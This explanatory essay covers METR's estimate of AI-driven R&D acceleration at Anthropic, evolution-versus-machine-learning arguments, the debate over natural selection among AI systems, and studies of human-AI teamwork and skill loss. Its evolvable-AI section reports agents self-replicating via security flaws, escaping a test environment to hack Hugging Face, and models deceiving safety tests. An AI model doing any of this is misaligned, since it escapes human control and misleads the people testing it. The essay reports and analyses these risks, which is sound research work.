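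Outside evidence has since raised the estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

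The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure depends heavily on how the index spaces its points. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, and most of these fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 may make the later rise look larger. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's list of limits.

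Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. A real acceleration seems likely on the public evidence, but a doubling is only a reasonable guess.

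Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure for their own work, saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it could be roughly true and still fit a doubling for the company as a whole. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs, the project would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 percent, of its former time, making it 1.85 times as fast. Even if the AI-assisted half took no time at all, the project would only be twice as fast.

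Doubling the speed of research once also does not make the process self-sustaining, because each improvement may take more research than the last. Suppose AI has cut the time between model generations from 12 months to 6, and each new generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes twice as much research as the last, the gap stays at 6 months. If it takes 1.5 times as much, the gap shrinks to 4.5 months, then 3.4, and keeps shrinking. If it takes three times as much, the gap grows to 9 months, then 13.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.

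The process at Anthropic still depended on people in October 2026. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, though they saw signs that this would change. METR found no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would clearly stop progress within the next year, but it was not confident about this because it had changed its mind several times as more data came in. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

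### One expert in 25 years, or a copy in minutes

A simplified example compares the costs of people and machines. It uses assumed round numbers and starts with an AI system that can do everything a human expert does, at the same speed.

| | Human expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the first | 25 years | 1 year |
| Cost of the first | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Time to produce another | 25 years | Minutes, if a server is ready |
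| Cost of another | $500,000 | $40,000 (a tenth of a $400,000 server) |
| Working hours per year | 2,000 | 8,760 |

The first AI system costs 2,000 times as much to produce as one expert. A thousand experts would cost $500 million and provide 2 million hours of work a year. Since each copy of the system works day and night, 229 copies on 23 servers could supply the same hours. The servers would cost $9.2 million, but the owner would first have to spend $1 billion on training the system, so the machines would still cost about twice as much as the experts.

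The machines become cheaper than people at about 2,000 experts. For 10,000, the people would cost $5 billion and the machines about $1.1 billion. These sums leave out wages, electricity and replacement servers. Training all 10,000 people at once would still take 25 years.

Suppose instead that the system can do only 40 percent of the work reliably. The owner would still need 6,000 experts for the rest, and buying more servers would not reduce that number. If a new version released the next year could do 60 percent, the owner could install it on every server in an afternoon and would need only 4,000 experts. A better way of training experts, introduced for children born in 2026, would not produce its first expert until 2051.

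## Does machine learning outpace biological evolution?

A better way of training experts takes 25 years to show results, and natural selection needs many generations of that length to change the average person noticeably. AI companies release better models several times a year. People therefore often say that machine learning outpaces biological evolution, by which they may mean any of three claims. The first, that machines change faster than human biology, is right. The second, that machine learning finds good designs more efficiently than natural selection does, is partly right. The third is that machines will overtake people as a result. Machines may well overtake people, but the first two claims are not good reasons to expect it.

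### Half a point per generation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the gap between the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per child, and the average for their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. R, the response, is how far the next generation's average moves.

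Suppose people with higher IQs had slightly more children, so that the average parent scored 101 in a population with a mean of 100, a selection differential of one point. If heritability is 0.5, the children will average 100.5, because part of the parents' advantage came from upbringing and luck, which are not inherited genetically. At 25 years a generation, selection this strong would take 50 years to add one point and 750 years to add 15. Choosing the best of ten embryos is much stronger selection and could add about 7 points in one generation, but only in families that use it.

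Recent selection may not even favour ability. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues at deCODE genetics reported that, among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, people with higher polygenic scores for education had fewer children and had them later. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations (SDs) per decade. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so the whole genetic component may have fallen two or three times as fast. If IQ had fallen by 0.03 SDs per decade, the loss would have been less than half a point. Measured intelligence rose by about three points per decade for much of the same century, so better environments easily outweighed any genetic decline.

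Fossils show that the brains of human ancestors grew from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in roughly three million years, doubling in size about every 1.9 million years. METR's time horizon for AI systems has recently doubled about every four months. Brain volume and time horizons measure different things, but the doubling times differ by a factor of more than five million, and no sensible conversion between the two measures would make up for that difference.

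Biological evolution is much faster in organisms that reproduce quickly. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, and a population can become resistant to an antibiotic within weeks. Human evolution is slow mainly because human generations are long.

### How much selection can store

Efficiency depends on how much a process gains from each trial, however long the trial takes. The gain can be measured in bits. If half the young in each generation survive to breed, survival sorts them into two equal groups, which provides one bit of information. In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay showed that in a species that reproduces without sex, where all new variation comes from mutation, the genome can then gain at most about one bit per generation.

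Sex raises this limit because it shuffles the parents' genes, so one child can combine good variants from both. MacKay treated a genome as G places, each with either a good or a bad variant. If each place is independently equally likely to have either, the number of good variants per individual has an SD of √G/2. Keeping the best half of the population raises the average by 0.8 SDs. For a genome with 100 million such places, the SD is 5,000, so the survivors average about 4,000 more good variants than the population did before selection. MacKay's limit for sexual species is therefore roughly √G bits per generation.

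In that model, only the number of good variants affects survival. In real populations, accidents and famines also kill people, and selection acts on teeth and immune systems as well as brains. Robert Worden's 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution* put the total gain at a few bits per generation for a typical species, and the gain for any one part of the body, such as the brain, at a small fraction of a bit. He concluded that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee brain by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design information. The two limits differ by a factor of thousands. The true figure for human intelligence depends on how strongly ability affected the number of surviving children, which nobody can measure for the distant past.

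Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, a language model predicts the next word in many pieces of text. A program measures the errors and calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher value would have made them larger or smaller, and by how much. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Testing a trillion weights one at a time would take a trillion trial runs for a single step, but gradient descent adjusts them all with about as much computation as three runs. Evolution has no equivalent of this calculation, so when an animal dies young, nothing identifies which of its genes was at fault.

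Gradient descent can also store far more information than evolution has stored in the human genome. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that language models can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, could hold about 100 gigabytes. The human genome, which took billions of years to evolve, has about 3.1 billion letters of 2 bits each, or less than 0.8 gigabytes.

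The genome contains instructions for building a brain that can learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text Meta used to train Llama 3, whereas gradient descent fills in the weights of a network that people have already designed. Many design choices, such as which kinds of layers to use, have no slope for gradient descent to follow, so engineers still make them using theory and trial and error.

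Simple models of random mutation also underestimate natural selection. Watson, Mills and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) that the mechanisms of variation, selection and inheritance themselves evolve. For example, one genetic change can lengthen a limb's bones, muscles and blood vessels together because they respond to one another as they grow. A random mutation is therefore more likely to produce a useful change in the limb than if each part needed a separate mutation.

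### Evolution's 10^41 operations

Ajeya Cotra estimated the total computation behind human intelligence in a 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The figure was meant as a cautious upper estimate of the computing power developers might need to train an AI system able to transform the economy. Her "evolution anchor" adds up the computation done by all the nervous systems in the line from the first animals with neurons to humans. The total is about 10^41 operations (single additions or multiplications).

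A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose 10^21 small, worm-like animals were alive at any time and each nervous system did 10^4 operations a second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, the total is 3 × 10^41 operations. A similar calculation for people assumes that about 100 billion have lived and that each brain did 10^15 operations a second for 30 years.

| Process | Rough number of operations |
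|---|---|
| Evolution from the first neurons to humans | 10^41 |
| All human thinking so far | 10^35 |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 model | 4 × 10^25 |
| One person's thinking over 30 years | 10^24 |

Even a training run a thousand times larger than Llama's would use less than a trillionth of the evolution anchor. This could mean that evolution was an extremely inefficient way to search for intelligence. Most of the anchor's operations helped worms find food, and AI developers have built very capable systems with far fewer than 10^41 operations.

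However, the developers started with what evolution had already produced. They used human brains to design their networks and human writing to train them. If the thinking behind that writing is included, the total computation is closer to 10^35 than to 10^25. This would hold even if the estimate for the brain were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Nobody has produced a general intelligence by machine learning without extensive human help. The nearest examples are in games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person without studying human games, but its designers had given it the rules and a clear definition of winning. Gradient descent is much more efficient than natural selection at improving a network when there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Nobody knows whether it could find intelligence from scratch with less computation than natural selection.

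Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that the history of life on Earth may also make intelligence look too easy to evolve. The same amount of evolution might produce no intelligent life on most similar planets, but intelligent observers would still find that it had evolved on their own.

### The faster human rival

People can also become more capable through cultural evolution, in which they copy, change and pass on skills, tools and ideas. The share of adults who can read rose from about one in eight in 1820 to about seven in eight today, an increase that took eight generations and required no new genes.

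The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) calculates in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that a brain changing its connections twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the population's genes once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, and one update in a brain is not equal to one round of selection. But people today have nearly the same genes as people who lived 10,000 years ago, so culture must account for most of what people have since learned to do.

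Cultural evolution is a fairer comparison for machine learning than biological evolution is, but machine learning and cultural evolution are hard to separate. Models learn from text and code that culture produced. AI research is also a form of cultural evolution, because engineers publish methods, copy their competitors and keep what works. If a model discovers a better way to prove a theorem or design a drug trial, people can learn it too. A model can read far more of humanity's written knowledge than any person can, but it has less access to skills that people learn by watching and practising.

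### Is human evolution a good model for AI training?

Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI capability across many fields that leaves existing safety methods ineffective. They often cite human history as a precedent. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to spacecraft.

Pope thinks the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Most animals go through billions of learning steps in a lifetime, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes carry over. Once people could pass on knowledge through language and teaching, they began to use a vast capacity for learning that already existed.

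To recreate this situation, a developer would have to give millions of models billions of learning steps each, delete them all, and then slightly adjust the design of the next batch. No sensible company would do that. Companies spend most of their computing budget on training a few large models and keep the results, so Pope sees no untapped source of learning that could suddenly make AI improve a billion times faster. He still thinks rapid growth is possible if AI systems help with AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance.

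Pope also rejects a common argument about goals. Natural selection favoured a desire for sex because sex led to children, but people now use contraception. Some researchers conclude that an AI system could similarly abandon its developers' aims once it leaves training. Pope replies that each person learns from birth in their own surroundings, so a Stone Age person and a modern person are more like two models trained separately on different data than one model moved to a new setting after training.

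Pope's argument about wasted learning applies less well to AI after training. A released model normally forgets what it learned in a conversation, much as an animal's knowledge dies with it. If companies found a reliable way to keep and combine what millions of copies learn at work, capability could rise quickly for a reason similar to the one he gives for humans. The jump would probably be smaller, because companies don't use a billion times more computing power to run models than to train them.

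### Natural selection among machines

A faster rate of change doesn't imply a higher endpoint. A sunflower grows much faster than an oak but never becomes as tall. Because humans evolve slowly, their inborn abilities will hardly change this century without genetic intervention, so machines would overtake them if AI progress continued far enough in every field. Only evidence about AI itself can show whether progress will continue that far.

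Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, argued in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will themselves evolve, and that selection will make them dangerous. He relied on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ in their traits, those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits.

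AI systems seem likely to meet all three. There are many different models, companies keep and copy the ones that perform well, and new versions resemble old ones. Hendrycks expected competition to push companies and governments into handing more decisions to the most effective agents, which would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Animals mostly cooperate with relatives or with others who can return the favour, and Hendrycks doubted that either kinship or reciprocity would lead advanced AI systems to treat people well.

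In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet breeders have made many of them gentle by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and say that AI systems would become "feral" only if they began to copy themselves without human control.

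Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition has to favour selfish machines. Aircraft became safer in a competitive industry because passengers avoided dangerous airlines and regulators set standards. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either, since an army could deliberately select weapons systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger.

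Deception is a problem for the comparison with dogs. A dog can't work out what its breeder wants and pretend to be gentle until it has had puppies, but an advanced AI system might hide a trait from the people testing it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system already has the selfish aims Hendrycks was trying to explain. That is a reasonable answer to his argument about evolution, but a developer's model could still be deceptive for some other reason.

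### Evolvable AI

The dispute resumed in April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Eörs Szathmáry is known for his work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells. The paper defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which whatever is best at copying itself spreads.

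Its main reply to Boudry and Friederich is that breeding AI differs from breeding animals. A farmer who selects cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems deceive people and avoid control. The release also warns that imperfect control favours systems that evade it, as pesticides favour resistant insects.

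Suppose 100 of 1,000 model variants tend to evade oversight, and a safety test catches 90 of them. The ten that pass may have traits that make the tendency hard to detect. If developers build the next 1,000 variants from those that passed, these traits can spread, and the test may catch a smaller share of the evasive variants next time.

An evolving system can be harmful without being intelligent. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes a digital example from the paper. More than 30 years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Although Ray had not programmed them to, some programs evolved into parasites that saved effort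 by using other programs' copying instructions, and some hosts then evolved resistance.

Müller and colleagues therefore think that AI able to evolve towards greater complexity could be a more important milestone than artificial general intelligence, which they call "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity" (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*).

AI could also evolve faster than living things because its changes don't have to be random. An animal can't pass on a skill it has learned through its genes, but an engineer or an AI agent can build what one model has learned into the next version. Harris (2026) models this process in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replacing random mutation with deliberate design. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more a person or machine plans the changes, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that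 blind selection tends to produce.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July to a critical letter from Boudry to the journal. Their original paper had said that no known agent could fully replicate itself. The reply cites two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, without explicit instructions to do so in the 2025 experiment and by exploiting security flaws in the 2026 one. The reply acknowledges that this ability did not evolve. It would help AI systems begin to evolve, but their copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences and survive long enough to copy themselves again.

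The same caution applies to an incident that month, when agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* saw this as the end of the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. The agents did escape their developer's control for a time, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI is fully domesticated. But the commenter doesn't describe agents producing descendants that changed over generations, so the incident was not an example of evolution.

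Boudry thinks today's models only appear to deceive, because a model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. That is too strong, because a developer who chooses between versions partly by how safe they seem in tests may copy one that misleads the testers.

The two sides are closer on policy. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control over the copying of AI systems, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that can replicate themselves. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators need a measurable way to decide when a system is evolvable enough to require such controls.

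### A market of twenty agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how selection might work among commercial AI agents. They set up groups of 20 agents that used the same Claude model but had differently worded instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

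One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent needed to be right at least 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. The other market had no fines but charged agents one unit for each token they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens, the average in the first round, lost 209 units and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37 to 10 percent.

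Selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, though nobody had rewarded errors, because the model needed to write out its working to get the arithmetic right. One surviving set of instructions began "You are a silent calculator". The agents could not have planned this because they never learned the payment rules or saw their results. In a third group, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67 percent. That rise could have been chance, but the rewriting alone clearly did not cause the collapse.

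The experiment supports Hendrycks's view that competition can produce traits nobody wanted. It doesn't show that competition produces selfish or power-seeking machines, because the surviving agents were merely brief and usually wrong. The market was also unusual in paying the same for right and wrong answers. Most customers would stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. They might not notice a similar drop in accuracy in legal research or medical advice, where checking an answer can take as long as producing it.

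### Humans and AI as one organism

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a different outcome, in which people and machines evolve together. They argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. Their model is the origin of complex cells, when one ancient microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Mitochondria can no longer reproduce outside the cell, so what helps the cell usually helps its mitochondria, and vice versa.

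Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes major transitions that only change how living things store and pass on information from those that also create a new, larger unit on which selection can act. Writing and computers changed how people store information but did not join people and their machines into such a unit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a human and an AI that evolved as one unit would need further organisation to count as a single mind.

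Rainey and Hochberg's idea is speculative, and present-day AI is far from fulfilling it. A person and an AI system would become one unit of selection only if they succeeded or failed, and left descendants, largely together. Today one model serves millions of people, users' children don't inherit it, and its owner can replace it while its users carry on without it.

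## Does working with AI make people more capable?

People who can still work without an AI model may be no more capable than they were before they used it. Suppose a lawyer who can't read Spanish uses an AI system to review Spanish contracts. The system lets her do work she couldn't do before, but without it she is back where she started, unless she has learned some Spanish along the way. If her client finds that the reviews are just as good without her, the system has replaced her, even though the client still gets the same number of contracts reviewed. Better output, greater ability and replacement are different results, but people often cite evidence of better output as if it showed greater ability.

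### Is a pair better than its better half?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Effects are given in Hedges' g, the standardised mean difference from the stimulant trials with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23).

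Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy on their own and 69 percent with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy on their own and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

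Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better partner by 0.35. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better partner uses just 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. That comparison is also demanding, because an employer has to choose between a person and a machine before knowing which will do better. Even so, the two analyses agree, and the studies they cover are almost entirely different. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, although no experiment in the analysis was designed to test whether this was the cause.

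### Chess teams

Chess was once the favourite example of a human and a computer playing better together than either could alone. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he played a match in which he and his opponent could each consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the machines.

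This advantage faded as the programs improved. Early programs misjudged long-term plans, and a strong player could tell when they did. Later ones had few such weaknesses, and today a person who overrules the strongest program usually picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, most top-level games end in draws.

A human partner finds it especially hard to contribute in chess. The whole position is on the board, so the person has no information that the program lacks, and the rules define what counts as winning. Much other work differs in both respects.

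### What can a person add to a stronger system?

A person can improve on the output of a system that is better than they are if they have information it lacks. For example, a patient may tell her doctor that she has stopped taking a tablet because of the cost. If nobody has recorded this, the doctor can correct a system's prescription that was right according to the file. The doctor can do this without being cleverer than the system, but only until someone enters the information.

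Checking can also help, because recognising a mistake is often easier than producing the right answer. Its value depends on how often the system is wrong. If a reviewer corrects half of a system's wrong answers but wrongly changes 5 percent of its right ones, then over 100 questions she improves the expected score only if the system got at least 10 wrong.

| System's right answers | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Her net contribution |
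|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 3.5 | +11.5 |
| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 4.75 | −2.25 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 4.95 | −4.45 |

Her contribution falls to zero when the system is right about 91 percent of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.55), even though she is as good at her job as before. Above that level, the owner would get more right answers by ignoring her. A brain implant that gave her a faster link to the system would not change this.

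A more careful reviewer, who spoiled only 1 percent of the right answers, would remain useful until the system reached 98 percent. If each uncorrected error did ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the original reviewer would remain useful until the system reached 99 percent. But the last few errors are probably the hardest to notice, so a real reviewer may catch fewer than half of them.

Besides improving an AI's answers, people can contribute the authority to decide. A couple planning a house decide whether they want a bigger kitchen, and an answer from architectural software isn't right if it goes against their wishes. A judge's signature makes a ruling binding even if software drafted every word. People can keep this authority after they no longer improve the answers, in which case it gives them power without adding to capability.

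### Code written and software released

Programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records, so the best evidence on finished work comes from software. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to build a simple web server. Those with an early AI assistant finished 55.8 percent faster. Unlike most programming jobs, the task was self-contained and started from scratch.

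METR (2026) describes two trials on real work. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers' estimates of how AI affected their time were too optimistic by about 40 percentage points.

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. With AI, the ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 percent less time and the new recruits 4 percent less, but both margins of error included no effect. The trial also lacked data from developers who refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thinks that AI was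 speeding up developers by early 2026, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. The 19 percent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is little evidence of how current tools affect developers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting. The monthly average per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

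AI may not have caused all of that rise. When the researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was a gain of 46 percent. The true figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra changes were at least not padding.

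Human review did not keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share with an automatic review rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but slowly accumulating faults would not show up in that figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30 percent of those from the most heavily automated contributors.

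Much of the extra code people write with AI never becomes a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared AI users with similar developers from a year earlier. The gains from AI shrank at each step towards a finished release.

| What developers produced | Output after adopting three generations of AI tools (1 = before) |
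|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which code is of little use without human work at the later stages, such as review and launch. A simplified version with equal weights is:

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, C is the amount of code and H is the human work that follows. All three start at 1. The power of −3 comes from their estimate that the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means code substitutes poorly for that human work. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to 1.24. Even with infinite code, Y would be only 1.26. This limit holds only while people do the later stages, so AI that could also review and launch software reliably would remove it.

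More software does not mean more useful software either. More new apps appeared on most of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them.

This helps explain why people report larger gains than companies can find. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher may use AI to make a polished chart in ten minutes that would once have taken a day, but without AI she would not have spent a day on it. Even the lower estimates may be too high, because METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group.

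There is a similar gap at Anthropic. METR (2026) reported in July that contributors' average code output had risen eightfold, far more than the rough doubling in the company's pace that METR estimated in October.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

In a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, Brynjolfsson et al. found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15 percent, with the largest gains among the newest and least skilled. Studies of programmers differ on who gains most. Demirer et al. found larger effects among less active developers. He et al. found no clear difference between junior and senior engineers, though managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained most. They also cite some earlier studies in which experienced developers got most of the benefit.

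The results conflict partly because the tools supply different things. The support assistant was trained on the company's past conversations, so it could give newcomers what the best agents already knew. In programming, AI supplies plenty of code, and the scarce skill is noticing subtle errors in it, which takes experience. The developers in METR's first trial knew their own projects very well, so they had less to learn from the AI.

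Who gains more also depends on how the gain is measured. Suppose that with AI, a novice goes from 2 pull requests a month to 4, and an expert from 20 to 30. The novice has gained more in percentage terms (100% against 50%), but the expert has gained more in pull requests (10 against 2). If the expert also has to review the novice's extra work, a study that counts only code will include the novice's gain but leave out the expert's time spent reviewing it.

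People also differ in how much they use AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and they warn that uneven use could widen gaps in skill and income.

Large gains from AI are not always good news for novices. Someone far below the system's level can improve a great deal just by copying its answers, but an employer could get the same answers without the novice. An expert gains less from copying but can add more to the system's answers.

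### When the tool is off

Several trials have tested how people perform alone after working with AI. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the control group in practice, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that another version of the AI, designed to guide students through problems, largely avoided this harm.

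Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some adults AI help with a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning before the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of those three, against 74 percent for the control group. But AI users could copy answers to pass the check meant to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. A second experiment tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent. In the AI group, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between these users.

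In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance, but averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was widest in debugging, the skill people need to check AI-written code.

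Users may not notice that they have learned less. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with AI help and then without it. Those who did better with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31), yet the helped group rated their own success in the unaided round higher than the control group rated theirs. Participants who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better alone than people who had never had AI help.

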